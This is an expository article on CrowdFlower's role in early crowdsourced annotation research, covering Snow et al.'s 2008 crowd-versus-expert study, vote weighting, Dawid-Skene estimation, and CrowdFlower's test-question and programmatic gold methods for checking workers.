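# CrowdFlower and early research on crowdsourced annotation for language processing and machine learning

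## How a crowdsourcing company came to co-author annotation research

CrowdFlower was a San Francisco company that sold human judgments in bulk. Clients brought it many small questions, such as whether a web page answers a search query, and it passed them to people who answered online for a few cents or less. Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded the company in December 2007 as Dolores Labs. Within a year one of its employees, Brendan O'Connor, had co-written *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008) with Rion Snow, Daniel Jurafsky and Andrew Ng of Stanford University. They tested whether untrained people hired this way could label language data as well as experts, and found that the pooled answers of several such people were usually as good as experts' labels. CrowdFlower's staff later published research on how to check the people doing the work.

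### Why language processing needed labels

Programs that process language mostly learn from examples. To build one that decides which sense of the word "president" a sentence uses, researchers collect sentences and have people mark the right sense in each one. These marks are called annotations, or labels. Researchers train the program on some of the labelled sentences and test it on the rest by comparing its answers with the human ones. If the labels are too few or wrong, the program learns badly and researchers can't accurately measure its performance.

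For most of the field's history, labels came from experts, meaning trained annotators. A gold label is an answer that researchers accept as correct, usually because experts gave it. Snow and colleagues list the large expert-made collections the field relied on, including TreeBank, PropBank and FrameNet, and say that building them took an enormous amount of time and money. For TimeBank, another of these collections, annotators had to find the events in a text and then say how pairs of events relate in time, choosing from fourteen relations such as "before", "during" and "includes". Work like this requires someone to write the rules, teach them to annotators, and pay the annotators for the time it takes to read slowly.

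Companies had the same problem with business data. Yahoo needed to know whether two hotel records described the same hotel, or which words in a product description were the brand. In *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data* (2007), Su, Pavlov and colleagues write that a firm like theirs got such labels from in-house editors, whom it had to recruit, train and replace, or from cheap contract workers managed by a service bureau. Both workforces were hard to expand. To save effort, firms often collected only one person's judgment per item, even for gold labels, so a single mistake could be recorded as the correct answer.

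Some researchers tried to get labels without paying for them. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish designed the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word, which becomes a label for the picture. This works well if the task can be made fun, which probably isn't possible for comparing hotel records.

### How Mechanical Turk worked

In 2005, Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that ran until 30 September 2026. Customers, called requesters, wrote short web forms with one or more questions. Amazon called each form a Human Intelligence Task. The requester set the payment, the time limit, and how many different workers should answer. Workers browsed the tasks and did as many as they liked.

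After the answers came in, the requester alone decided whether to approve or reject each one, and only approved answers earned money. A requester could also pay bonuses, and could restrict a task to workers with a good approval record or a passing score on a test. Amazon transferred the money and passed messages between requesters and workers. It identified workers by account, and requesters saw only an anonymous ID, so a request for ten answers guaranteed ten different accounts, although one person could break the rules and answer twice from two accounts.

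The marketplace was interesting for annotation because requesters could ask for several answers per item. Any one worker might be careless or misread the question, but if ten workers' mistakes are unrelated, they tend to cancel out when the requester takes a majority vote or averages their numbers. At a cent or less per answer, ten workers' answers could cost less than one expert's.

The pay was very low. Su and colleagues saw one requester offering two cents for copying thirteen fields from a scanned mortgage document and another offering 68 cents for transcribing an eight-minute podcast. Workers kept taking the mortgage tasks even though they were tedious.

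### The studies that came first

Su and colleagues believed theirs was the first public study of this kind of data collection. They disguised the platform as "System M", but Snow and colleagues list the study among experiments on Mechanical Turk. Beginning in October 2006, the Yahoo team ran eleven experiments of 300 questions each, in which workers matched hotel records or extracted the age group, brand or model from product descriptions. The team usually collected three answers per question and paid one cent for each approved answer. With Amazon's half-cent commission on each, three answers cost up to 4.5 cents. The team paid a worker only if at least one of the other two gave the same answer.

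Voting raised accuracy in all eleven experiments. In one of the brand experiments, 77% of individual answers matched Yahoo's gold labels, compared with 85% of voted answers. Speed depended on how strictly the requester screened workers. When only workers with a perfect score on a twenty-question test could match hotels, the voted answers were 82% accurate and took 361 minutes to collect. With no test, they were 78% accurate and took 53 minutes.

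It is less clear whether the entrance test selected good workers. Su and colleagues generally found little correlation between workers' scores on the test and their accuracy on the paid questions. One worker labelled age groups with 97% accuracy in one experiment and 49% in another. Each experiment often had only ten to thirty workers, so a couple who answered many questions could also swing the result, and the best age-group labels came from the run with no test. On this evidence, the test was a weak guarantee of accurate work. CrowdFlower later built its quality control around checking workers during the job.

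In the Yahoo experiments, workers sometimes gave better answers than the gold labels. For example, Yahoo's own data listed the model of a children's shoe as "adidas Piccolo IV Infants & Toddlers", while the workers voted for "Piccolo IV". Average earnings ranged from $0.78 to $3.06 an hour across the experiments, and the vast majority of workers earned well below the minimum wage.

By 2008 several groups were studying related questions. Aniket Kittur, Ed Chi and Bongwon Suh had Mechanical Turk workers rate fourteen Wikipedia articles and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. Snow and colleagues summarise that study as showing how much good results depended on building checks into the task. In computer vision, Sorokin and Forsyth (2008) reported in *Utility data annotation with Amazon Mechanical Turk* that workers labelled images quickly, cheaply and well,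 and that a requester could check and control the quality. Alexander Sorokin, who later joined CrowdFlower, also wrote free software for other researchers. ROS's *Humans Helping Robots See* (2009) explains that they could use it to send pictures to Mechanical Turk and have workers draw boxes around people or outlines around hands.

Victor Sheng, Foster Provost and Panagiotis Ipeirotis did more theoretical work on labels that are sometimes wrong. They asked which items should get another label and how a learning program should account for the remaining uncertainty. Snow and colleagues cite this work and say they mostly kept to simple ways of combining answers because they wanted to find out whether the workers were a good source of labels.

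This question had become pressing because researchers were already relying on the workers. Preslav Nakov had used worker-written paraphrases of 250 noun compounds as the gold standard for judging a program. Michael Kaisser and John Lowe had used workers to help build a question-answering dataset covering 8,107 questions. According to Snow and colleagues, neither study compared the workers' output with an outside gold standard. Their 2008 paper made that comparison on five language tasks for which expert labels already existed.

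### Dolores Labs and its blog

Dolores Labs had a commercial reason to care about the same question. It resold the labour of Mechanical Turk workers to companies that did not want to manage the marketplace themselves, and its product was worth buying only if the workers' answers were right. Boing Boing reported in March 2008 that the company had classified documents for the online publisher Scribd, labelled message-board posts about stocks as buy, hold or sell, extracted prices from shopping sites, and judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Most of these are the kind of annotation task that academic researchers set for experts.

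The founders decided the name Dolores Labs sounded too much like research, and by the official launch in 2009 they had renamed the company CrowdFlower. It later became Figure Eight, and the data company Appen bought it in March 2019.

In 2008 the company's blog published small experiments and arguments about method, which varied widely in rigour. In April it ran an empirical test of search engine relevance. That November, *Mechanical Turkey* (2008), a post on the search blog The Noisy Channel, praised a similar project by Omar Alonso and colleagues at A9, Amazon's search subsidiary, who priced 2,500 relevance judgments, with five workers on each, at $125. Someone from Dolores Labs replied that the company had done this earlier in the year but that "we didn't rigorously evaluate the data", unlike in its language processing work. The commenter was then amused to notice that the A9 paper cited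 the company's blog post.

O'Connor argued about relevance there too. Search researchers had proposed asking people which of two results is better, on the grounds that comparing is easier than scoring. He objected that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of results, while the number of scores grows only in step with it. On a fixed budget he would rather buy more workers per result and average away the noise. (A requester can get by with far fewer pairs if people's preferences are consistent enough to sort by, a complication he mentioned and disliked.)

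He also posted unfinished work on his personal blog. In *Bias correction sneak peek!* (O'Connor, 2008), he sketched a way to correct workers' numerical ratings. For each worker he fitted a line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the gold answer for an item and *y* is the worker's answer. The intercept *b* captures a habit of rating too high or too low, and the slope *a* captures a habit of stretching or squeezing the scale. Solving for *x* gives a corrected answer, (*y* − *b*)/*a*. To combine several workers, he weighted each corrected answer by *a*²/*σ*², where *σ* is the spread of that worker's answers around the line. This gives little weight to erratic workers and to workers whose ratings hardly change when the true value does.

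He wrote that some of the corrections were "hilariously bad", which is expected when *a* is close to zero because the formula divides by it. Even so, when he tested the method on items he had not used to fit it, the combined answers matched the gold labels better than a plain average did. In October 2008 he added a note that the model did not work in all cases and that the final paper used a simpler one. The published version for numerical ratings keeps the personal offset and drops the stretching.

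### O'Connor's part in the paper

Before joining the company, O'Connor took bachelor's and master's degrees at Stanford in Symbolic Systems, roughly cognitive science. According to his staff page, UMass Amherst's *Brendan O'Connor*, he worked at the start-ups Powerset and Dolores Labs/CrowdFlower between 2006 and 2009. Powerset, where he worked first, was building a search engine that would interpret ordinary language, and later became part of Microsoft's Bing. Snow was meanwhile a Stanford doctoral student under Ng and Jurafsky. He researched how to get programs to learn networks of word meanings, according to a talk listing on the events site Upcoming (2008).

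The paper lists O'Connor at Dolores Labs, 832 Capp Street, San Francisco, with a company e-mail account, and the other three authors at Stanford departments. On 9 September 2008, a month before the paper appeared at a conference in Honolulu, he published a condensed version on the company blog under the title "AMT is fast, cheap, and good for machine learning data" (AMT is Amazon Mechanical Turk). A footnote in the paper refers readers to that post for follow-ups and public comments. This was unusual for a conference paper, and it made a company's blog the official place to discuss the result. The paper does not describe how the four authors divided the work.

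O'Connor then left for a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, which he finished in 2014, and became an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He studies racial bias in language technology and what text can reveal about society. He kept some connection with crowdsourcing research, and in 2010 he and Snow both sat on the programme committee of a workshop on using Mechanical Turk for speech and language data. Biewald sat on the programme committee of the *WSDM 2011 Workshop on Crowdsourcing for Search and Data Mining*, alongside people from Amazon, Microsoft and eBay. Vitor Carvalho, Matthew Lease and Emine Yilmaz organised that workshop.

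### Who stood to gain

Dolores Labs, which employed one of the paper's four authors, sold crowd labour and so had an interest in the paper's conclusion that such labour was good and cheap. The acknowledgments thank Biewald for discussions and Dolores Labs for its "generous support", but do not specify whether that support was money, staff time or something else. Amazon also had an interest. Its cloud division, AWS, promoted Mechanical Turk with an interview in which Snow said the marketplace gave his team about 10,000 annotations a day.

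The US government also helped fund the work, through a question-answering programme for intelligence analysis run by the Disruptive Technology Office. Yahoo, which had obtained encouraging results, bought labels and did not sell crowd work, so it is harder to attribute the 2008 findings to salesmanship.

If the commercial interest did any harm, it was most likely in the choice of tasks. Snow and colleagues say they picked five that they expected untrained people to find natural and learnable, and that needed only a multiple-choice answer or a number. A customer could infer little about harder work from good results on those tasks. The scoring would have been harder to bias, because most of the gold labels came from datasets that other researchers had built for their own purposes. Snow and colleagues also put the task designs and all the workers' answers online, so anyone who doubted the conclusion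 could rescore the labels.

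## The 2008 experiment: comparing crowd workers with experts

Snow and colleagues had ten Mechanical Turk workers label each item in their five tasks. They kept the instructions short and, where they could, gave an example of each possible answer.

In the emotion task, workers read news headlines and rated each from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They also rated how negative or positive each headline was overall, from −100 to 100. In the word similarity task, they scored pairs of words from 0 to 10, where "boy" and "lad" belong near the top and "noon" and "string" near the bottom.

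In the other three tasks, workers chose between options. For textual entailment, they decided whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that a government plans to raise oil prices. For event order, they saw two highlighted verbs in a passage and chose which event happened first. For word sense, they read a paragraph containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of an organisation, the head of a country other than the United States, or the US president.

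The measure for the choices was the share of items on which the workers' majority vote matched the gold label. The measure for the ratings was the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

| Task | Items | Measure | Result with ten workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 100 headlines, seven ratings each | Correlation with experts' average | 0.694 | $2.00 |
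| Word similarity | 30 word pairs | Correlation with earlier ratings | 0.952 | $0.20 |
| Entailment | 800 sentence pairs | Match with gold labels | 89.7% | $8.00 |
| Event order | 462 verb pairs | Match with gold labels | 94% | $13.86 |
| Word sense | 177 paragraphs | Match with gold labels | 99.4% | $1.76 |

The experiment collected 21,690 labels for $25.82. This total seems to exclude Amazon's commission, since paying ten workers two cents each accounts for the whole $0.20 spent on the word similarity task. The workers finished that task in under eleven minutes, while the entailment task took 89 hours.

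Snow and colleagues give two different sizes for the entailment task. They first say they collected ten answers for all 800 pairs, then attach the 89.7% to 100 pairs. The larger number is almost certainly right. Their cost summary lists 8,000 entailment labels, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, who reanalysed the labels in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (2010), describe ten answers on each of 800 pairs from 164 workers, with the same 89.7%.

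Whether these results count as expert quality depends on what they are compared with, and for most tasks the available comparison was loose. On parts of the entailment data, experts had agreed with one another 91% and 96% of the time, so the ten workers fell slightly short. In an earlier study of word similarity, ten people had reached 0.958, almost the same as the workers' 0.952. Nobody had published a figure for expert agreement on the simplified event task or on "president". For "president", Snow and colleagues instead used the best existing program, which scored 98%. The workers' vote differed from the gold label on one paragraph, about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The gold label classed him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

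### Averaging ratings in the emotion task

The emotion task allowed a much closer comparison, because six experts' separate ratings of the same headlines were available. Snow and colleagues correlated each expert's ratings with the average of the other five. Across the seven ratings, the mean correlation was 0.603 for an expert and 0.433 for a single worker measured against the same five-expert averages. The gap was tiny for anger (0.444 for a worker, 0.459 for an expert) and large for surprise (0.201 and 0.464).

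They then tested how many workers it takes to match one expert. For each group size from one to ten, they averaged the ratings within every possible group of workers and treated each average as one person's rating. Four workers reached 0.613, slightly above the single expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers did not match the expert, reaching 0.689 against 0.711.

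The paper's figure of 875 "expert-equivalent" labels per dollar comes from this result. Two dollars bought 7,000 worker ratings, or 3,500 per dollar, and the calculation assumes that four worker ratings are worth one expert rating.

That calculation compares the workers with a single expert. Averaging removes noise from experts' ratings too, and Snow and colleagues did not test groups of experts against groups of workers. In his interview for AWS, Snow said that ten combined answers were "better than that of expert annotators", but the paper supports this only for individual experts. A standard formula for the effect of averaging gives a rough estimate for groups. If the experts were equally good and made unrelated errors, two of them averaged would correlate with five others at about 0.70, roughly what ten workers achieved. Even if it took five workers to match each expert, the labels would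 be very cheap, so this weakens the claim about quality more than the claim about cost.

Snow and colleagues also report that experts agreed better with a pool of experts and workers than with other experts alone, and suggest that workers' ratings can improve a gold standard. The evidence is weaker than it looks because of a mistake in the table, where two averages seem to have been swapped. The table lists the experts' average agreement with each other as 0.580, rising to 0.607 with workers in the pool. But the seven figures above the 0.580 average about 0.602, and the paper gives 0.603 elsewhere. The 0.603 appears in the neighbouring column, where the correct average is 0.580. The real rise is from 0.603 to 0.607, and it comes entirely from anger; agreement on the other six ratings together fell slightly.

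### Majority votes and where to set the threshold

For the multiple-choice tasks, Snow and colleagues took a majority vote and broke ties at random. Suppose three workers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such workers, it is right 94.2% of the time.

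Adding a tenth worker to a majority vote of nine does not make the result more accurate, because the tenth vote can change the outcome only by creating a tie, which a coin toss then breaks.

Voting can't remove a bias that most workers share. Paun and Simpson (2021), in *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators*, compare the 2008 entailment answers with the gold labels. Workers were right on about 80% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, but on only 66% of the pairs where it didn't, so they were biased towards "yes". If all ten workers had these rates and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, close to the 89.7% that Snow and colleagues observed.

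One remedy is to require more than half the votes for a "yes". In the same idealised case, counting every five-five tie as a "no" raises accuracy from 91% to 94%, because ties are over five times as common when the true answer is "no". Choosing such a cut-off from data is called threshold calibration. O'Connor wrote about it for the Dolores Labs blog in 2008 and announced the post on his own site as *Turker classifiers and binary classification threshold calibration*.

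### Giving better workers more weight

A threshold treats all workers alike, but on the entailment task many people did only the minimum of twenty items while a few did a large share of the work. One careless person could therefore supply many of the answers, so Snow and colleagues tried a weighted vote, in which each answer counts according to the worker's record on gold labels.

For a question with the answers Y and N, the rule is:

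log [P(Y | answers) / P(N | answers)] = Σ log [P(answer | Y) / P(answer | N)] + log [P(Y) / P(N)]

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the true answer is Y, given the workers' answers, so a positive value means Y is more likely than N. The sum on the right has one term per worker, which compares how often that worker gives this answer when the truth is Y with how often they give it when the truth is N. The last term accounts for how common Y and N are in general, and it is zero if they are equally common, as Snow and colleagues assumed.

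In the simplest version, each worker has a single accuracy *a*, and their vote has the weight log [*a* / (1 − *a*)]. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds *a* / (1 − *a*). The odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for a worker who is right 90% of the time and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If a 90% worker says "yes" and two 60% workers say "no", the combined odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favour of "yes", even though most workers said "no". A worker who guesses at random has odds of 1, which don't change the result, and an answer from a worker who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite.

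Snow and colleagues used the full version, which keeps separate error rates for each true answer. This matters when a worker leans toward one answer. For example, a worker might say "yes" to 95% of the items where "yes" is right, but also to 50% of the items where it is wrong. If both kinds of item are equally common, this worker's accuracy is 72.5%, and the simple version gives each of their answers odds of about 2.6. But their "yes" is weak evidence, with odds of 1.9 (0.95 / 0.50), and their "no" is much stronger, with odds of 10 (0.50 / 0.05). If this worker says "no" and an unbiased worker with 80% accuracy says "yes", which has odds of 4, the simple version favors "yes" by 4 to 2.6, while the full version favors "no" by 10 to 4.

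The weighted vote raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on entailment, averaged over groups of two to ten workers, and by 3.4 points on event order. Word sense had no room for improvement. For the emotion ratings, a similar correction for each worker's usual offset and spread raised the correlation by only 0.6% on average.

Snow and colleagues calculated the figures for entailment and event order by splitting the items into twenty parts. They estimated the workers' error rates from nineteen parts, tested the weighted vote on the remaining one, and repeated this for each part. No item helped set the weights used on it, but each test relied on gold labels for 95% of the items. Snow and colleagues present the method as needing "a small amount of expert-labeled training data", and a customer who already had gold labels for 95% of a dataset would have little need for crowd workers. The experiment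 does not show how much of the gain would remain with, say, fifty gold labels.

### Judging workers without gold labels

Snow and colleagues used a model of observer error that is older than crowdsourcing. It comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patients' medical records and estimated how often each observer was wrong when nobody knew the right answer. Snow and colleagues instead estimated the error rates from gold labels, which Dawid and Skene's method does not need.

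The method gives each worker a grid of probabilities, which *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) calls an error matrix. It has a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the worker might give. The method commonly starts with provisional labels from a majority vote. The computer treats these as correct and works out each worker's error matrix and how common each answer is. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, much as in the weighted vote. The new probabilities give new error matrices, and the two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing. Workers who often agree with other reliable workers gain influence.

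A model of annotation can favor a different category from the one most annotators chose. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter describe a case in which two of three annotators choose the rarer of two categories and the most accurate annotator chooses the other. The model gives the majority's choice a probability of only 11%.

Paun and Simpson report that, on the 2008 entailment answers, the method recovers 743 of the 800 gold labels, or 93%, about three points more than majority voting. A variant that gives all workers one shared error matrix recovers 709, so the benefit comes from estimating each worker's errors separately. Much of the improvement on this task was available without any gold labels, which partly addresses the concern about how many Snow and colleagues used.

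Still, Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a method that learns only from agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators are consistently wrong. Gold labels provide an outside check, and CrowdFlower later used this kind of check by mixing test questions with known answers into the work.

The weighted vote and Dawid and Skene's method both assume that, given the true answer, workers make mistakes independently of one another. This assumption fails on hard questions. Paun and Simpson give the example of a text that calls European Union membership a "strategic necessity" for Turkey, paired with the hypothesis "Turkey to join the EU". Several workers could easily misread this in the same way, and both methods would count their shared misreading as separate pieces of evidence.

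There were probably many such items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman collected twenty fresh answers on each of the 800 pairs, and the pattern fitted best if workers were guessing almost at random on about 20% of the pairs. Differences between workers could not explain the pattern alone. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) fitted Dawid and Skene's model to the 2008 answers and found that it predicted too many pairs with a middling number of "yes" votes. Adding a difficulty score for each pair brought the predictions closer to the real votes. The methods can still pick good labels when the assumption fails, as the 93% shows, but the odds they produce tend to be overconfident.

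### Training a program on workers' labels

Snow and colleagues also used the labels to train a program that predicted the emotions in a headline from its words. Each word's score for an emotion, such as anger, was the average anger rating of the training headlines that contained it. A new headline's anger score was the average of its words' scores, excluding any word that had not appeared in training. They trained the program on 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others.

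They trained one version on each expert's ratings and compared its predictions with the average of the other five experts' ratings. The mean correlation was 0.122. Versions trained on one worker's rating per headline reached 0.137. With ten workers' ratings per headline, the mean correlation was 0.191.

One worker rating trained a program better than one expert rating, which is odd because single workers agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with each other. Snow and colleagues tentatively suggest that individuals, including experts, tend to have strong biases, and that a program trained on one expert learns that expert's biases. A single set of worker ratings may come from several people, whose biases partly cancel. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report testing it, which they could have done by building training sets that took each headline's rating from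 a randomly chosen expert.

The difference may not need much explanation, because both programs predicted the ratings poorly. A correlation of 0.137 means the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in the experts' ratings, and 0.122 means about 1.5%. Snow and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference. The program trained on a single set of worker ratings did better on five of the seven scales and worse on joy and on the overall positive or negative score. For the overall score, their table lists two workers as enough to beat an expert, but it gives 0.146 for the workers and 0.159 for the expert.

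### How hard the tasks were

The 99.4% accuracy on word sense comes from one noun with three senses, which a program could already tell apart 98% of the time. Many common words have more senses, with finer differences between them, and untrained workers had less favourable results in later studies of harder tasks.

The event-ordering task was also much easier than TimeBank's own task, which used fourteen relations. Snow and colleagues left out events expressed by nouns and kept only pairs of verbs that TimeBank had already marked as strictly before or strictly after. Workers were asked which event came first, and they did not see events that overlapped or contained one another. The experts' published agreement of 77% was for the full task, so it can't be used as a benchmark for the workers' 94%.

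According to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, the benchmark's organisers had also filtered the entailment pairs, dropping some 400 before publication because the experts disagreed or an organiser objected. The workers' instructions were stricter than the experts'. The experts could accept a conclusion that was very probable but not certain, whereas the workers had to assume nothing beyond the text and check that it implied every part of the hypothesis. Some of the 10% of pairs on which the vote and the gold label differ may therefore reflect the difference in instructions rather than workers' mistakes.

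## How CrowdFlower checked workers while they worked

The weighted vote and Dawid and Skene's method both start once the answers have been collected, when the bad ones have already wasted time and usually money. CrowdFlower instead tested workers during the job, showed them their mistakes and removed those who made too many. Its staff described the system in *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011).

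Oleson and colleagues objected to correcting answers afterwards because it causes delay, requires extra labels and leads to disputes over rejected work. Workers have reason to dispute a rejection when they learn that their answers were bad only after they have done the work. Late correction can give less weight to answers from someone who has misunderstood the instructions, but that person keeps making the same mistake until the job ends.

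### From training to removal

CrowdFlower's test questions, called gold units in its papers, looked like ordinary items. Workers first saw them in a training stage, which they had to pass before starting the ordinary items. CrowdFlower then hid more test questions among those items. A worker who got one wrong saw the correct answer and the reason for it, and could contest the answer.

The right to contest mattered because customers wrote many of the test questions and sometimes got them wrong. *Annotating Named Entities in Twitter Data with Crowdsourcing* (Finin, Murnane and colleagues, 2010) describes using CrowdFlower to label names in tweets. The system paused a job when too many answers came from workers who were failing the tests, and one such pause helped the researchers find and correct faults in their test questions. They could also "forgive" a worker for a missed question. Mistakes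 in the test questions could cost workers money. When McCreadie, Macdonald and Ounis used CrowdFlower for *Crowdsourcing a News Query Classification Dataset* (2010), workers removed for low scores went unpaid.

CrowdFlower measured each worker's accuracy as:

accuracy = 1 − (test questions missed / test questions shown)

A worker whose accuracy on test questions fell too low got a warning, and then lost access to the job if their accuracy did not recover. With a threshold of 70%, for example, a worker who had missed two of eight test questions would stay in the job with an accuracy of 75%, but missing three would put them below the threshold, at 62.5%.

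With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the score. A worker who guesses at random on yes/no questions has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, and a 6% chance of getting at least fourteen out of twenty. A worker who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of falling below the 70% threshold on ten questions, and a 9% chance on twenty.

Later CrowdFlower jobs often began with a six-question quiz. With a 70% threshold, workers had to get at least five questions right. About a third of workers with 80% accuracy would fail such a quiz, while 11% of workers guessing at random on yes/no questions would pass. In *Combining machine learning, crowdsourcing and expert knowledge to detect chemical-induced diseases* (2016), 290 workers took an entrance quiz with a 70% threshold and 134 passed, though some of those who failed were probably capable of the work.

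### Choosing the mix of test answers

A worker can also pass without reading anything if most test questions have the same answer. If the correct answer is "no" for 80% of them, a worker who always answers "no" will be 80% accurate.

McCreadie and colleagues asked workers whether search queries were about the news. Probably no more than 10% were, so a worker who always answered "no" would score about 90% on a representative set of test questions. The researchers therefore used more news queries in the tests. In the larger of their two sets, 47 of the 61 test questions were about the news. This may have been an overcorrection, since a worker who always answered "yes" would have scored 77%.

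CrowdFlower and eBay studied how to check workers in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010). Workers judged products that a shopping site returned for a search. They labeled a result "Matching" if it was the product the shopper most likely wanted, and "Not Matching" if it was related but wrong, such as an iPhone case for the search "iPhone". They could also choose "Off Topic" or "Spam". Workers first had to complete twenty training items, and then saw five test questions for every twenty ordinary results.

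Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five versions of the job, which differed only in the mix of correct answers among the test questions. Five workers who were passing the tests judged each result, and the majority vote decided its label. In the set used to score the workers, 82.67% of the results were "Not Matching".

| "Matching" in test answers | "Not Matching" in test answers | Workers who passed training | Average worker's accuracy | Precision of vote | Recall of vote |
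|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.7% | 8% | 19 | 69.0% | 0.921 | 0.865 |
| 58% | 23.3% | 18 | 70.8% | 0.932 | 0.917 |
| 45.3% | 47.3% | 25 | 74.9% | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| 34.7% | 56% | 37 | 76.3% | 0.932 | 0.863 |
| 12.7% | 84% | 17 | 79.0% | 0.912 | 0.921 |

Precision here is the share of "Not Matching" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of truly "Not Matching" results that the vote labelled correctly.

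Majority-vote accuracy was highest, at 87.67%, with the most balanced mix (third row), and was 85% with the mix that resembled the data (last row). Le and colleagues concluded that test answers should be spread evenly. They argued that workers notice when one answer dominates, come to expect it and miss the exceptions.

That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Individual workers were most accurate with the mix that resembled the data. Le and colleagues discount this because always answering "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, more than the average worker scored in any of the five groups. This is a fair objection to measuring accuracy, but it also applies to the accuracy of the vote.

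The groups were also small. Of the 255 workers who came to the job, only 116 passed the training, and the comparison between 87.67% and 85% used groups of 25 and 17. The smallest test set that fits the published percentages has 600 results, which would make the gap 16 results. Le and colleagues give no significance test. They write that every measure of the vote peaked with the balanced mix, but recall was slightly higher with the mix that resembled the data (0.921 against 0.919). Recall also dropped to 0.863 in the fourth group, between two groups at about 0.92, and nothing about the mixes explains the drop. If chance caused that drop of five or six points, it could easily have caused the accuracy gap of less than three.

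The "uniform" mix was balanced only between the two main labels, with 7.3% "Off Topic" answers and no "Spam". The share of "Off Topic" answers varied from 3.3% to 19.3% across the groups, so the groups differed in more than the balance between the main labels. Some workers may have remembered earlier runs of the job, in which about 80% of results were "Matching".

A lopsided mix lets careless workers pass as a matter of simple arithmetic, so there is a case for a balanced one regardless of this experiment. After Le and colleagues' study, it is still uncertain whether balance also helps honest workers do better.

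### Making test questions automatically

Writing test questions by hand is slow, and workers soon run through a small set. At the rate used in the eBay job, a worker would see all of a ten-question set over forty ordinary items. The questions would then repeat, and a worker who remembered them could pass without doing the other items properly. Oleson and colleagues report that workers' accuracy fell from 97% to 85% as they learned the test questions.

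Their solution was programmatic gold, which means test questions that a program makes by altering items whose correct answer is known. Suppose the job is to check whether business listings are accurate:

1. The job's designers look for mistakes that workers commonly make, such as approving a listing without checking the city.
2. They write a rule that creates this kind of error, for example by replacing the city with a different one.
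3. The program applies the rule to a restaurant whose listing is known to be right. The name and street stay the same, but the restaurant is now in another city.
4. The correct answer to the altered item is that the listing is wrong. The program knows what it changed, so it can also produce the explanation for a worker who misses it.
5. The altered listing goes into the job among the ordinary ones.

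The designers can apply one rule to thousands of listings, so a worker is unlikely to see the same question twice. They can also aim the questions at a particular mistake, which makes the feedback more useful as training.

Oleson and colleagues ran one experiment on 9,659 business listings. In another, the supply of test questions grew from 10 to 22,000. They concluded that the method reduced the manual work of managing a job and improved the results. At the eBay job's rate, one worker would get through 88,000 ordinary items before the 22,000 questions ran out, so memorising them would be impractical.

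The method works only if each item has one correct answer that the alteration reliably changes. If the restaurant belongs to a chain, it may have a branch in the other city, and a worker who finds that branch could be marked wrong for a correct answer. The correct answer for every altered item is "wrong", so the designers must also include enough unaltered items to stop workers from passing by rejecting everything. Designers can also write rules only for the mistakes they have thought of.

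The evidence for programmatic gold came from CrowdFlower, which sold it and also applied for a patent on the method. The patent, *Evaluating a worker in performing crowd sourced tasks* (Biewald, Hester and colleagues, 2013), was granted two years after the paper. Its inventors were the paper's six authors and the company's co-founder Chris Van Pelt.

### Workers who knew the answers

Workers can share the answers to test questions, so a worker may know an answer the first time they see the question. Su Lab (2015), a biomedical research group, published data from a CrowdFlower job in which this probably happened. Workers read a passage and chose one of four answers about whether it described a chemical as causing a disease. The job had 52 test questions and a 70% threshold.

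Five workers, who may have been programs, varied their answers on the 52 test questions and scored between 87% and 98%. Yet each repeated a single answer for all 230 of their ordinary items. Three of the five always answered that the highlighted terms were mistaken, a choice other workers seldom made.

A worker saw six test questions in the quiz and then one on each page, alongside five ordinary items. After 46 pages, the worker had seen all 52 test questions and done exactly 230 ordinary items. Because each test question came up only once, these workers could not have learned the answers by repetition under the same account. They may have had a list of answers from other workers or from other accounts of their own. Su Lab suspected that some were computer programs, since they typically spent under ten seconds on items that should have taken at least twenty.

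These five workers supplied more than a fifth of the answers the job required. CrowdFlower's system did not remove them because they scored high on the test questions, and a vote weighted by those scores would have counted their answers more than those of many honest workers. Su Lab found them by looking for workers whose answers to the other questions were all the same or spread almost evenly over the choices. This check flagged 14 of the 208 workers, but it can also flag honest people who did only a few items, and one of the 14 had answered just five.

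Programmatic gold would make such a list much harder to compile, but a group of workers could still share the rule used to create the errors. Anyone who knew that the test listings had the wrong city could check only the city.

### Tests by outside researchers

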